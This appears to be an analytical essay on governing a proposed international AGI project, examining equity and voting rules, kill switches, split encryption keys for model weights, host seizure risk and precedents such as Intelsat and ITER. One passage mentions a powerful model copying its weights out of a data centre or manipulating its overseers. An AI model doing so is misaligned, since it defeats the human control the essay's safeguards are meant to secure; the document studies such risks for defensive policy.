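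The permanent treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), based each member's investment on its actual use of the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The first option alone would have let a member with 40% block any substantive decision, but the second meant that the United States needed three other governors on its side to stop one that the rest of the board wanted. A separate assembly gave each member state one vote on matters such as amendments to the treaty. Comsat lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

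Intelsat's membership grew from 85 countries in about 1973 to 148 in 2001, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The American share fell as other countries used the satellites more. GAO put it at 19% in 1996. It was 21.8% in July 2001, when Intelsat became a private company, still four times the share of the next largest investor.

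The United States itself had helped to end the arrangement. From the mid-1980s it encouraged private satellite companies to compete with Intelsat, and undersea fibre-optic cables added to the competition. The new companies complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits. Intelsat's own decision-makers thought that an intergovernmental body moved too slowly for the market. In 2000 Congress passed a law that made Intelsat's American licences conditional on privatisation. The old investors received shares in the new company in proportion to their stakes. A small treaty body, ITSO, remained to check that the company kept serving poorer countries. It still exists and offers training to member states (ITSO, 2026).

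### MacAskill's nine founders

MacAskill's draft of January 2026 names nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The draft adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because advanced chip production depends on them. Other countries may buy in later, and so may individuals and companies worth more than $1 trillion. Forethought divides the equity as follows.

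| Holder | Equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| States in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries yes, companies and individuals no |

States in good standing are non-members that follow the project's rules. They share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. In the draft, only members are promised "influence" over decisions, so these states may receive money from their equity but no votes. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board.

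Founders would pay in proportion to their equity. Suppose the project raised $1 trillion, MacAskill's figure for the largest training run at the end of the decade, and gave the 10% away. The United States would then pay about $578 billion and the other eight founders about $167 billion, or $21 billion each on average. That money would give the eight no power over ordinary decisions. These need a simple majority, and the United States has 52% of the votes, so the others could not pass or block anything without it, even if they all voted together.

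The others can affect the major decisions, which include the choice of company to develop the AI, limits on the values and loyalties built into it, deployment, the release of model weights, the standing of non-members, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. According to the draft's summary, these decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

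The list of major decisions omits some important matters. The draft bars members from training models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project approves and oversees the work, and it lets the project change that threshold. Neither the approval nor the change is on the list, so under the draft the United States could raise the threshold alone or exempt an American company from the ban. It could also decide alone to start training a more capable model, unless the project's safety policy, which does need a two-thirds vote, prevented it. The founders' control over deployment might take effect only after the project had used the new model internally to speed up its research.

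### Counting to two thirds

If all the equity counts, the United States needs 14.7 more percentage points to reach two thirds. The other founders have 15, enough to supply them with a third of a point to spare. If companies bought the whole 23% and unvoted shares did not count, the total would fall to 77 points and the United States would have two thirds on its own.

| Equity that counts towards the total | American share | Points still needed |
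|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except 23% owned by companies | 52/77 = 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' | 52/67 = 77.6% | None |

The United States would hold two thirds of the votes alone if companies and individuals bought 22% of the equity, which is only part of what they could buy. Their shares would not count in the vote. If the 10% for states in good standing also carries no votes, private buyers would need to buy only 12%.

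If unvoted shares count toward the total but only founders can vote, the founders have 67 points between them and need 66.7 to pass a major decision. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block one by abstaining. The same percentages can give the United States sole control of the vote or give almost every founder a veto, depending on whether unvoted shares count, which the draft does not specify.

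The draft treaty text makes votes proportional to equity and requires two thirds of the "vote share". Since companies have no votes, the more natural reading is that their shares are excluded, which favours the United States. The text also omits the rule about six founders, which appears only in the summary and in a table of proposals. If governments signed the text as it stands, the United States could be able to make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. This could be true from the first day, because the 23% goes on sale in stages. If unsold shares do not count, the United States starts with at least 67.5% of the vote, while the project is choosing its developer.

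MacAskill presumably did not intend this, because he says the rules for major decisions should meaningfully constrain American power. Defining the total and putting the six-founder rule in the treaty would easily fix it. Intelsat's formula would also work, because requiring 12.5 points beyond the largest holder's own votes makes that holder find partners however much equity counts.

Even the six-founder rule is only a moderate constraint on Washington. The United States would need the support of any five of the other eight founders, and these could be the five smallest. All eight are close American allies, so Washington could also put pressure on them outside the treaty. But any four founders could together block a major decision, and the draft gives founders power beyond their votes through kill switches and parts of the encrypted model.

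### Other ways to vote

International organisations use a "bewildering variety" of voting rules, according to Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations*. Forethought's rough survey, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), reports that after the Second World War about 45% of intergovernmental bodies decided by majority with equal votes, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted their members' votes.

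One state, one vote is simple and treats states as equals. CERN uses it, and when a simple majority is enough, a minority cannot delay decisions. But powerful states will not let a majority of weaker ones decide things that matter greatly to them. They agreed to equal votes in the UN General Assembly after making sure its resolutions would not be binding. The United States apparently stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because it could not get weighted votes. Equal votes among MacAskill's founders would let New Zealand and four others direct a project built mostly on American money and companies, which no American government is likely to accept.

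Vetoes make it safer to join, because nobody can force a decision on a member that holds one. They can also cause deadlock, as in the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution. For AGI, deadlock could be useful if a model stays switched off until members approve it, but dangerous if the model is already running and members must agree to stop it. The draft requires a two-thirds vote to deploy a model but has no special rule for withdrawing one. The United States could presumably withdraw a model by simple majority, while the other founders could not do so over American objections except by using their kill switches. A better rule would make approval hard and suspension easy, for example by letting any three founders suspend a model for a month.

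Weighted voting attracts wealthy states, but weaker members may comply less because stronger ones can exploit them. The weights are also hard to change once they are in a treaty. The International Monetary Fund needs 85% of its votes to change members' quotas, which largely determine their voting shares. The United States alone has enough votes to block a change, and reform has stalled even though China and Europe have fewer votes than their economies would suggest. Intelsat avoided this problem by tying each member's investment share to its use of the system, so the American share fell without repeated political bargaining. MacAskill's proposal would fix the American share at 52%, with no mechanism to lower it as other countries grow.

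ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is the most encouraging example for a project that includes rivals. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The European Union pays the most and has 45.6% of the votes, while the others have 9.1% each, but decisions on the budget, new members and amendments must be unanimous. So China and Russia accepted weighted votes in an expensive technical project. However, the largest member did not have a majority, and nobody expected the reactor to make any country the dominant power.

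### China, Taiwan and everyone else

The best argument for a small founding group is speed. Within a month of the 1962 law that created Comsat, the American government decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the Intelsat negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that poorer countries would insist on equal votes. It agreed terms with its allies within two years of the law, then opened membership to others. If AGI is only a few years away, a conference of nearly 200 governments might not finish in time.

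The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have less than a tenth of the world's population. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the draft, he concedes that the plan underrepresents most of humanity, but defends it as perhaps the best that the United States would accept. He has also become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote the draft. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that the intelligence explosion will be milder and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what people want.

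The underrepresentation is worse than the equity figures suggest. With 67% between them, the founders could pass any major decision against the combined votes of every other country. Half of the 10% reserved for states in good standing would be shared equally, which would give each state less than 0.03% if 180 qualified.

A defender can point out that a purely American project would give those countries no votes at all. But Intelsat demanded nothing of countries that stayed out, whereas MacAskill's project would cut off AI-related trade with countries that kept training frontier models. A body that punishes outsiders for breaking its rules needs their consent more than a satellite company does. In a compromise modeled on Intelsat's later structure, the founders could keep control of technical decisions, while an assembly with one vote per state would decide which states are in good standing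 and how to share the benefits.

Leaving China out of the founding group is easier to defend on political grounds than on safety grounds. MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse China as a founder. He also prefers a coalition of democracies because he expects them to compromise more and to check one another's ambitions. Forethought acknowledges, however, that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. Under the draft, China would be invited to join later and buy some of the 23%. It would have to give up its own frontier training and accept American control of ordinary decisions, and even with the whole 23% it could not block a major decision alone. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building a small network of its own, which did the West no harm, but a rival AGI project could do a great deal.

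To make Chinese membership more likely, MacAskill would not make Taiwan a founder, although it qualifies by his own standard because its chipmaker TSMC is at present irreplaceable. Taiwan could instead invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a reduced price in return for chip factories. Intelsat faced the same problem. Taiwan joined as the Republic of China and left in December 1976. The People's Republic joined in August 1977 and declared Taiwan's earlier signatures "illegal and null and void". Beijing would very likely object to Taiwan as a founder, so the concession may be necessary for China to join. But the project would give up an essential supplier's full commitment in return for a Chinese decision that may never come, and Taiwan would bear most of the loss.

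MacAskill proposes handling unfair terms as Intelsat successfully did, by calling them interim and renegotiating later. The permanent terms would be due five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members could safely wait because the American lead was shrinking. With AGI the lead might grow, and Forethought admits that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. Within those five years, the project might also have built superintelligence under the original rules. Allies who want the equivalent of Intelsat's 40% cap would do better to write it into the first treaty, with a date, while the United States still needs their chips and chipmaking machines.

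## Keeping the computers and the model in shared hands

Votes restrain the country that hosts a data centre only as long as it respects them. Suppose four allied founders of MacAskill's project block the release of a new model, and the American government wants to use it anyway. If the machines are in Texas and an American company runs them, the government may be able to take control without sending soldiers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States might run such a project alone, and points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept contracts that it needs for national defence. It is unclear how much the law would allow in practice, but a contractor would find it hard to defy its own government on behalf of an international body.

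Forethought proposes physical safeguards against a takeover of this kind, such as the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. Half of the computers would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it. The draft treaty text includes only the division of the computers. The switches and the encryption are in the accompanying summary, so a government that signed the text as it stands would have no right to either.

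### Half the computers abroad

Half of the computers would be in the United States, partly to make the project attractive to the US government and partly because Forethought expects electricity to be cheaper and easier to expand there than in most other founding countries. The treaty text would let the other half go to a single founder, such as Canada, which could then seize as much as the United States could. Limiting each host's share would prevent this but require more sites.

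Dividing the computers reduces what a host gains by seizing them, though perhaps not by enough. If the project's training runs are three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, a host with half the computers could still do runs 1.5 to five times larger than the companies' by running them for as long as the project would have. The American government could also requisition private chips. The main benefit is that the other founders would still have computers they could use to continue the work or to bargain.

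Engineers will also want to train each model in one place, because training across several countries is slower. They might put the largest run in the United States and use the foreign sites to run finished models. Half of the machines would then be abroad, as the treaty requires, but the newest model would be entirely in American hands. The project could alternate between American and foreign sites for successive models, but Washington would be hard to persuade.

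A treaty could also forbid the host country to enter the project's site. Under a 1947 agreement, American officials may enter the United Nations headquarters in New York only with the Secretary-General's consent. MacAskill's draft has no such clause. Adding one would make a seizure plainly illegal and might deter a cautious host, but it would not stop a government that was determined to seize the site anyway.

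### Who can turn the machines off

A kill switch has to work while the host is trying to disable it. If the other founders send a shutdown command over a network, the host can cut the cable. The data centre may also have no connection to outside networks, because such an air gap is good security. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends air gaps for training sites and notes that they rule out remote shutdown. In her design, even the President would have to order a halt through a designated person inside the project.

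Each founder could instead post an official at every site and give that official the means to cut the power. This would work well if a model started to behave dangerously. If the host tried to seize the site, though, it would probably detain those officials first.

Having the machines stop by default would be safer. Each chip would need a new digital permit every week, signed by at least six founders, and officials could carry the permits into the building by hand. Any four founders could then stop the machines by refusing to sign, and a host that seized the site would have at most a week's use of it. But the permit check would have to work even when a government with expert engineers was trying to bypass it, and chips on sale today are not designed for that. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a defence contract with Nvidia to speed up work on controls built into chips, although she wants the controls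 for checking compliance with treaties.

If any founder can use the switch, any one of them can halt the whole project out of fear, by mistake or under pressure from a rival state. Suppose each of the nine had a 5% chance of doing so without good reason in a given year. If these chances were independent, the project would have a 37% chance of at least one needless shutdown that year (1 − 0.95⁹). If three founders had to act together, the chance would fall below 1%. Requiring three would do little to hinder a shutdown during a seizure, because eight founders would have a reason to act, but it could delay a shutdown too long if a model were escaping and the founders had only minutes.

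Hastings-Woodhouse addresses the same trade-off within a laboratory's staff. She would let even junior technical staff halt a training run immediately, but they would have to justify it within the hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior staff. A saboteur could still halt a run, but only briefly. The founders could adopt a similar rule, under which any one of them could stop the machines for a day but a longer stop would take three. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the person who carries out a halt should have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.

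The switch is also of little use to founders who do not know what is happening in the laboratory. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report regularly, such as every quarter, and also whenever training grows by a set amount or a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, she would adapt CRITIC, the American system for sending urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one. She suggests that the National Security Agency run the new channel. In a joint project, the other founders should object, since an American agency could delay the warnings they most needed.

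Forethought itself doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. It mentions Lukas Finnveden's milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and may destroy only its own. No ally could then stop the American machines. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their investment, the eight allies would together own only 22%, and the United States would still have its 78% after they destroyed all of theirs. Destruction is also a poor substitute for a pause, because a founder can destroy its chips only once.

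### Splitting a key

Someone who has copied the model file can run it on other chips even after the original machines are switched off, so the founders also need to encrypt the file and have a way to share the key. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It is based on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and three founders, A, B and C, want any two of them to be able to recover it. They do all their arithmetic modulo 11, which means dividing each result by 11 and keeping only the remainder.

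1. An organiser picks a random number, here 3, and writes down the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0.
2. A receives f(1), which is 10. B receives f(2), which is 13 and so becomes 2. C receives f(3), which is 16 and becomes 5. The organiser then destroys the formula.
3. When A and B meet, they see that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step. That is a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7.
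4. B and C also find a change of 3 per step. Going back two steps from B's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7. A and C can do the same.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. A's share of 10 is consistent with a secret of 0 and a slope of 10, a secret of 1 and a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible secrets. Because the organiser chose the slope at random, each secret is equally likely, so neither more computing power nor superintelligence would help a thief who has only one share.

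To require six founders out of nine, the organiser replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵ (modulo p)

Here s is the key, and p is a prime number larger than any possible key. The nine founders receive the shares f(1) to f(9), one each. Six points determine a curve of this kind, so any six founders can calculate s, while five learn nothing about it. To calculate s, the six multiply each share by a number that depends only on which founders are present, and add the results. For A and B in the small example, the multipliers are 2 and −1, which gives 20 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11.

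The founders would encrypt the model with a 256-bit key, split that key, and store copies of the encrypted file in several countries. This is much easier than splitting the model itself, because each share in Shamir's method is as large as the secret. Splitting a two-terabyte model nine ways would produce 18 terabytes of shares.

The organiser is a weak point, because whoever draws the curve knows the secret. The founders can do without an organiser if each picks a random number and splits it among all nine. Each founder then adds up the nine pieces it receives. These totals are valid shares of a secret that nobody has seen, the sum of all nine random numbers.

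Founders could also cheat or be careless. If B handed in 3 instead of 2, A and B would calculate 6 and fail to open the file. More elaborate versions of the method can expose a false share, but if four founders lost their shares, the encrypted model could never be recovered.

### Whether Washington needs a special key

Giving each founder an equal share does not match how the votes are divided. The United States has 52% of the votes, so no major decision can pass without it. But 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders exclude the United States, and any of those 28 could unlock the model against its wishes.

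The founders could easily give the United States a veto. They would make the key the sum of two random numbers, give one to the United States, and split the other so that any five of the eight allies could recover it. Unlocking would then require the United States and five allies, as a major decision does.

The allies should resist giving Washington a compulsory share of the key. With equal shares and an encrypted copy of the model abroad, they could respond to an American seizure by unlocking the model and running it on their half of the computers. If Washington held a compulsory share, it could seize its own half and leave the allies with a file they could not open. American negotiators will have the opposite concern, since equal shares would let six allies use the model over American objections. MacAskill's proposal for two thirds of the founders to agree implies equal shares but does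 not discuss this conflict.

### A model in use is unlocked

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but ordinary chips need the unencrypted weights in memory to run the model, and training changes those weights constantly. Once six founders have unlocked a model, the host's engineers could copy the weights, and the founders would have no control over the copy. Forethought proposes the split model only "if technically feasible", and this risk of copying is the main reason to doubt that it is.

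An AGI project would want to use its best model for research day and night, so the model would rarely be locked. A government planning to seize it would wait until it was running. Locking would therefore best protect the models in storage, which a government has the least reason to seize.

Shared control of a model is especially hard to maintain when training ends. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board approve each new model by supermajority before the project uses it internally. The founders could back up such a rule by withholding their shares until the board agreed. This would help with a gap in MacAskill's draft, which might give the founders control over deployment only after the project had used a model for its own research. But the training machines already have the unlocked weights when training ends. The founders would need to make sure that the machines encrypted the file and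 erased everything else, and cryptography cannot prove that nobody kept a copy.

Engineers have some partial remedies. Nvidia's H100 has a "confidential computing" mode that shields data from the cloud company's software and staff while the chip works on it. This would help against a dishonest employee, but it is not built to withstand a government that can take the chip apart. Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow for a frontier model.

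The founders could also divide a running model between countries, with the first half of its layers in Texas and the second half in Britain, so that neither host would have the whole model. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel there and back, so one conversation could produce at most about ten word fragments a second, although the machines could handle many conversations at once. Training this way would be much harder. The split would also require a permanent link between the sites, so the founders would have to give up the air gap.

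### More members, more ways in

Involving more countries gives spies more targets, but Forethought thinks that government involvement could make a model more secure than it would be at a private company. A RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights. A joint project would therefore probably be more secure than a company in 2026 but less secure than a well-run national laboratory.

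The risk a new member adds depends on what it receives. Giving New Zealand a share of the key adds very little, because a thief who steals one founder's share still needs five more. Hosting is more dangerous, because a thief who gets into a site where the model is running needs nothing else. A single site is better for guarding against theft, but several are better for guarding against seizure. Two or three host countries may be a reasonable compromise, with the other founders holding only shares of the key.

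Locks and guards cannot stop an engineer from going home with valuable knowledge, such as how to train the model more cheaply. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model might itself copy its weights out of the building or manipulate its overseers, even before training is complete. An air gap makes copying the weights harder but does not prevent manipulation.

The joint American and Chinese laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would give each side the model, so it has a different problem. The two governments could check that they had received the same file by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. But matching fingerprints would not show whether one side had a better model elsewhere.

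### The virus laboratory as a model

In *A Joint International AI Lab* (2025), Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy of the Canadian think tank CIGI use Biosafety Level 4 laboratories as precedents for the working procedures and decision-making needed to run a shared AI laboratory safely, according to a summary in the trade publication PYMNTS. They also discuss how to prevent leaks and unauthorised access, and how the laboratory should respond if advanced AI development threatened global security.

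Biologists work at one of four safety levels, depending on the danger of what they handle. Level 4 is for agents that spread through the air, carry a high risk of life-threatening disease and have no known treatment, according to *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post suggests that a similar scale for AI might replace infectiousness with a model's ability to copy itself. Such a scale would let a joint laboratory keep its strictest rules for its most dangerous models and do other work more cheaply. However, biologists often know roughly how dangerous a virus is before they bring it into the building, while AI developers may discover what a model can do only after training it. They would therefore have to use the strictest level for every large new model until tests showed that a lower one was enough.

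Biology also shows that strict containment does not keep a technology in a few hands. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that the number of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories was rising rapidly. A safety standard alone would not give a project a monopoly on AGI, because any government could meet the standard by building its own laboratory.

The comparison is most useful for accidents and theft. It is much less useful for seizure, because Level 4 laboratories normally belong to the country they are in, and their containment is not meant to keep the virus from that country's government.

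### What founders could install now

Some of these safeguards need no new research. Governments already know how to guard a data centre, disconnect it from outside networks and station foreign officials there. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, already uses secret sharing to protect a backup of the domain-name system's main security key. Seven people in different countries hold shares, and any five can help to restore the key.

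Nothing yet protects against a host government that controls the building and has plenty of time. Such protection would require chips that nobody can force to run without a permit, and a practical way to use a frontier model without exposing its weights. Research on either could fail, so founders who sign a treaty before it succeeds should not count on it.

Until then, the safeguards can make a seizure slower, more visible and less rewarding, and the rest depends on how the other founders respond. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could stop supplying the equipment and materials that chipmakers need. This would be a serious threat if AI kept improving at its usual pace, because the seized data centres would fall behind within a few years, but the embargo would come too late if the seized model could produce a much better successor within months.

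## Delay, cost and abuse of power inside a joint project

A joint project can fail even if every member complies with the treaty and nobody seizes a data centre. It may decide so slowly that outsiders overtake it, or it may build AGI and give a few officials more power than anyone can check. ITER, the seven-member fusion project in France, is a detailed example of the first danger. There is less evidence of the second, because no organisation has yet had the kind of power that AGI might bring.

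### ITER since 2006

When ministers signed the ITER treaty, the ITER Organization (2006) expected construction to cost €5 billion over ten years. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported that operation would start in 2016. By 2014 the cost had tripled and the start date had slipped twice, according to Science (2014). A 2016 plan moved the start to 2025, and the current plan moves it to 2034.

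| Year of estimate | Start of operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | €5 billion for construction |
| 2014 | 2020 | At least €16 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | €25.8 billion for Europe's share alone |

The last cost figure comes from the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending. Europe's share of the original budget was about €2.5 billion, so its cost has risen roughly tenfold, though part of the increase is inflation and the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. The delay is smaller than the dates suggest. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) explains that the start planned for 2025 was a brief test of an incomplete machine. The reactor's main experiments, which will use deuterium and tritium as fuel, have slipped by only four years since the 2016 plan, from 2035 to 2039.

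The project may also outlast its treaty, which expires in 2042. The council can extend the treaty by ten years, but the 2024 plan runs until 2059, so the members would have to amend the treaty or sign a new one.

The ITER Organization blames the project's delays on the pandemic, parts that nobody had made before, faulty components and optimistic planning. An independent assessment in 2013 put more of the blame on management. It found weak leadership, too many senior managers, and a council that acted only when all seven members agreed, which badly damaged the budget and schedule. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014).

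A reactor this difficult would probably have been late under any management. The James Webb telescope had a single lead agency, NASA, and it launched in 2021 after early plans for 2007. ITER has also improved. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director general, reports in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* that the project kept to its new schedule and stayed within budget in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

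ITER's funding from its members is now less reliable than its engineering. Its council has told managers to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of its income. That figure appears in *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie, which opposes the resulting job cuts.

ITER could survive an 18-year delay because nobody else was close to finishing a similar reactor. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI is justified entirely by a large lead over everyone else, and even an 18-month delay might lose that lead if China stayed out and kept training its own models. MAGIC, the single laboratory protected by a global ban, could proceed slowly for as long as the ban held.

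### Why sharing the work raises the cost

ITER's members contribute mostly components, not cash. They all want their own industries to learn how to build fusion reactors, so the treaty divides the parts among them, and each member places contracts through its own agency. As a result, six members made the superconducting cable for the magnets, and Korea and Europe each built part of the vacuum vessel.

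Every extra manufacturer has to buy tools and learn from its own mistakes. Suppose a factory's cost per item falls by 15% each time its total output doubles. Six factories that each make a sixth of the order would then end up with costs per item about 52% higher than one factory that made everything. Parts from different manufacturers also have to fit together, and ITER's central managers cannot dismiss a supplier that belongs to a member's agency. *Science* reported that when the managers and the agencies disagreed, the agencies sometimes went to their own governments' delegates on the council without telling the managers.

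Some of this spreading was unavoidable. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes a year of one kind of superconducting wire, and the reactor needed almost 700 tonnes. That would have taken 47 years at the old rate, but nine suppliers made it in about eight years.

Sharing contracts also keeps governments paying. The European Space Agency (ESA) gives each country's firms contracts in proportion to that country's contribution, a rule called geographical return. The industry group Eurospace, whose members benefit from the rule, concedes in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* that the rule fragments the work, but finds it hard to imagine what could replace the funding it secures. The former central banker Mario Draghi recommended scrapping the rule in a 2024 report for the EU. According to the financial site Eulerpool, he argued that it duplicates capacity and sends work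 to firms that are not the most competitive.

ESA kept the rule but is loosening it. Under a newer approach, the lead company chooses its suppliers, and each government then pays according to the contracts its firms have won. This should select better suppliers, but it would raise little money from allies for an AGI project. Most of the budget would go to chips and American AI companies, so firms in a country such as New Zealand might win almost no contracts, and their government would then owe almost nothing.

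Forethought's draft treaty could repeat ITER's problem, because it lets members contribute "in-kind services or products" instead of money. A founding member could offer a data centre that is only partly suitable, overvalue it and expect its own firms to run it. Requiring members to contribute cash would prevent this. They would still compete to host the half of the computers that must be outside the United States, but the project could choose the sites and the builders.

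### Hiring a company to do it

Forethought's plan relies on an existing company and American control of day-to-day operations to limit bureaucracy. This would avoid much of what went wrong at ITER, because one team would design the whole system, buy what it needed and answer to one manager. Intelsat worked in much the same way, with Comsat as its manager, and put its satellites into orbit.

However, the founders would not see the work directly. Under the draft, they would own the resulting models and limit the values and loyalties built into them, but the company's engineers would write the training code and run the tests. A board that only read the engineers' reports could not tell whether the model had a hidden loyalty.

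The contractor would also be hard to replace. By the second or third model, its staff would know things about training that no competitor did, and owning the patents and files would not give the project that knowledge. The founders' threat to hire another company would therefore weaken as the models became more powerful. If the project reimbursed the contractor's costs, the contractor would have little reason to economise, but a fixed price would tempt it to cut safety tests.

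The founders could employ their own engineers inside the company and pay a second firm to test every model. They should do this from the start, because Intelsat's members needed fifteen years to take management away from Comsat, and an AGI project might have only a few years.

### How a project could become a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, explain how the first AGI project could come to rule without anybody planning it. If its developers can make an AI reliably do what they intend, somebody must decide what it should do when its written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious candidate is the project's board. If the AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board would control a system that might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building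 a competitor, and the board would not have to give that power back.

A project's chance of achieving world domination depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and whether the project can sustain it without outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to succeed, because its government could take it over. A country with its own project has no government above it, but other states could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the model. A coalition would face fewer such threats, since many of the states able to make them would be members. A coalition is therefore more likely than a single country to achieve world domination, but the argument for a coalition is that domination by several governments would be less dangerous than domination by one.

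They support this with a calculation. If a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The advantage lasts as leaders change. If each country had five leaders in succession, a single country would have a 67% chance of having at least one leader who wants autocracy (1 − 0.8⁵), while the four countries would have a 0.8% chance of all having such a leader at the same time.

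The calculation's main weakness is that it treats the leaders as independent. If there were a 5% chance of a war or panic that made all four want emergency powers, the risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times the original figure. The risk also depends on the voting rules. In MacAskill's plan, an American leader would need the support of five of the eight other founders for a major decision. If all nine leaders had the same independent 20% chance, the risk would be about 0.2%, but it would still be 20% for anything the United States can decide alone. Allies who did not want autocracy themselves could also enable it by giving in to pressure from Washington.

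To support limiting the coalition to democracies, MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. That is much lower, but it is not very reassuring that nearly a third of the public in those countries holds this view.

### What a monopoly takes away

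A reader who replied to MacAskill and Hadshar's note objected that their plan could create a single point of failure, and wanted a system that could survive many failures at once.

Today, an engineer who thinks a laboratory is reckless can leave for a competitor, customers who distrust one model can use another, and outside researchers can compare several. If one project had the only frontier models, nobody outside it could show that a safer method worked just as well, or that the project was exaggerating a danger to justify keeping a model to itself. A mistake in its safety methods would also affect every frontier system in the world.

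The two main precedents, Intelsat and ITER, could both be compared with outside competitors. Private satellite companies made Intelsat look slow, and the European Court of Auditors now warns that fusion projects elsewhere could make ITER less relevant. An AGI monopoly would have no competitors, so it could be just as slow or wasteful for years without anyone being able to prove it.

Competition also makes laboratories rush, but a joint project could keep some of the benefits of competition by having two teams with separate managers and computers, each with the right to test the other's models and report to every founder. CERN works this way on a smaller scale. Two teams with separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, both found the Higgs boson in 2012, which made an error much less likely. For AGI, the arrangement would reduce the computing power available for each model by up to half. It would catch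 technical mistakes better than abuses of power, since both teams would still work for the same board.

### Who can sue and who can look inside

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so that no member can control them through its judges. The immunity protects them even when they do serious harm. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN is immune.

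Some organisations have less protection from lawsuits. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank arm that lends to companies, had only the immunity of a foreign government, which does not cover all commercial activity. The Indian villagers who had sued it over a power plant still lost, because the lower courts found that the case was essentially about conduct in India. Selling models would be commercial activity, so people harmed by an AGI project's models might be able to sue it in the United States. But a treaty can grant wider immunity, and MacAskill's draft has no clause on immunity.

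A joint project's negotiators will probably ask for full immunity, because a hostile state could use a lawsuit to force the project to reveal technical secrets. A compromise would protect the project's files but let a tribunal meet in private and award compensation. The tribunal would need the power to award compensation to do more than the World Bank's panel, which has heard complaints from people harmed by the Bank's projects since 1993 but can only investigate and report. The project's contractor should have no immunity, because otherwise no court could hold it responsible for its mistakes.

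Secrecy is harder to deal with, because an AGI project would have real secrets to keep. ITER had far fewer, but its council still restricted the 2013 assessment to a small group of senior managers and council members, fearing that outsiders would see the project as a major failure. The public learned the main findings because someone leaked the summary to the *New Yorker*. In 2026, according to Renouveau & Démocratie, the director general repeatedly reminded staff that disclosing the circumstances of the job cuts could lead to disciplinary action. The council's public statement, *38th ITER Council Meeting* (ITER Organization, 2026), praised the project's progress and did not mention the cuts.

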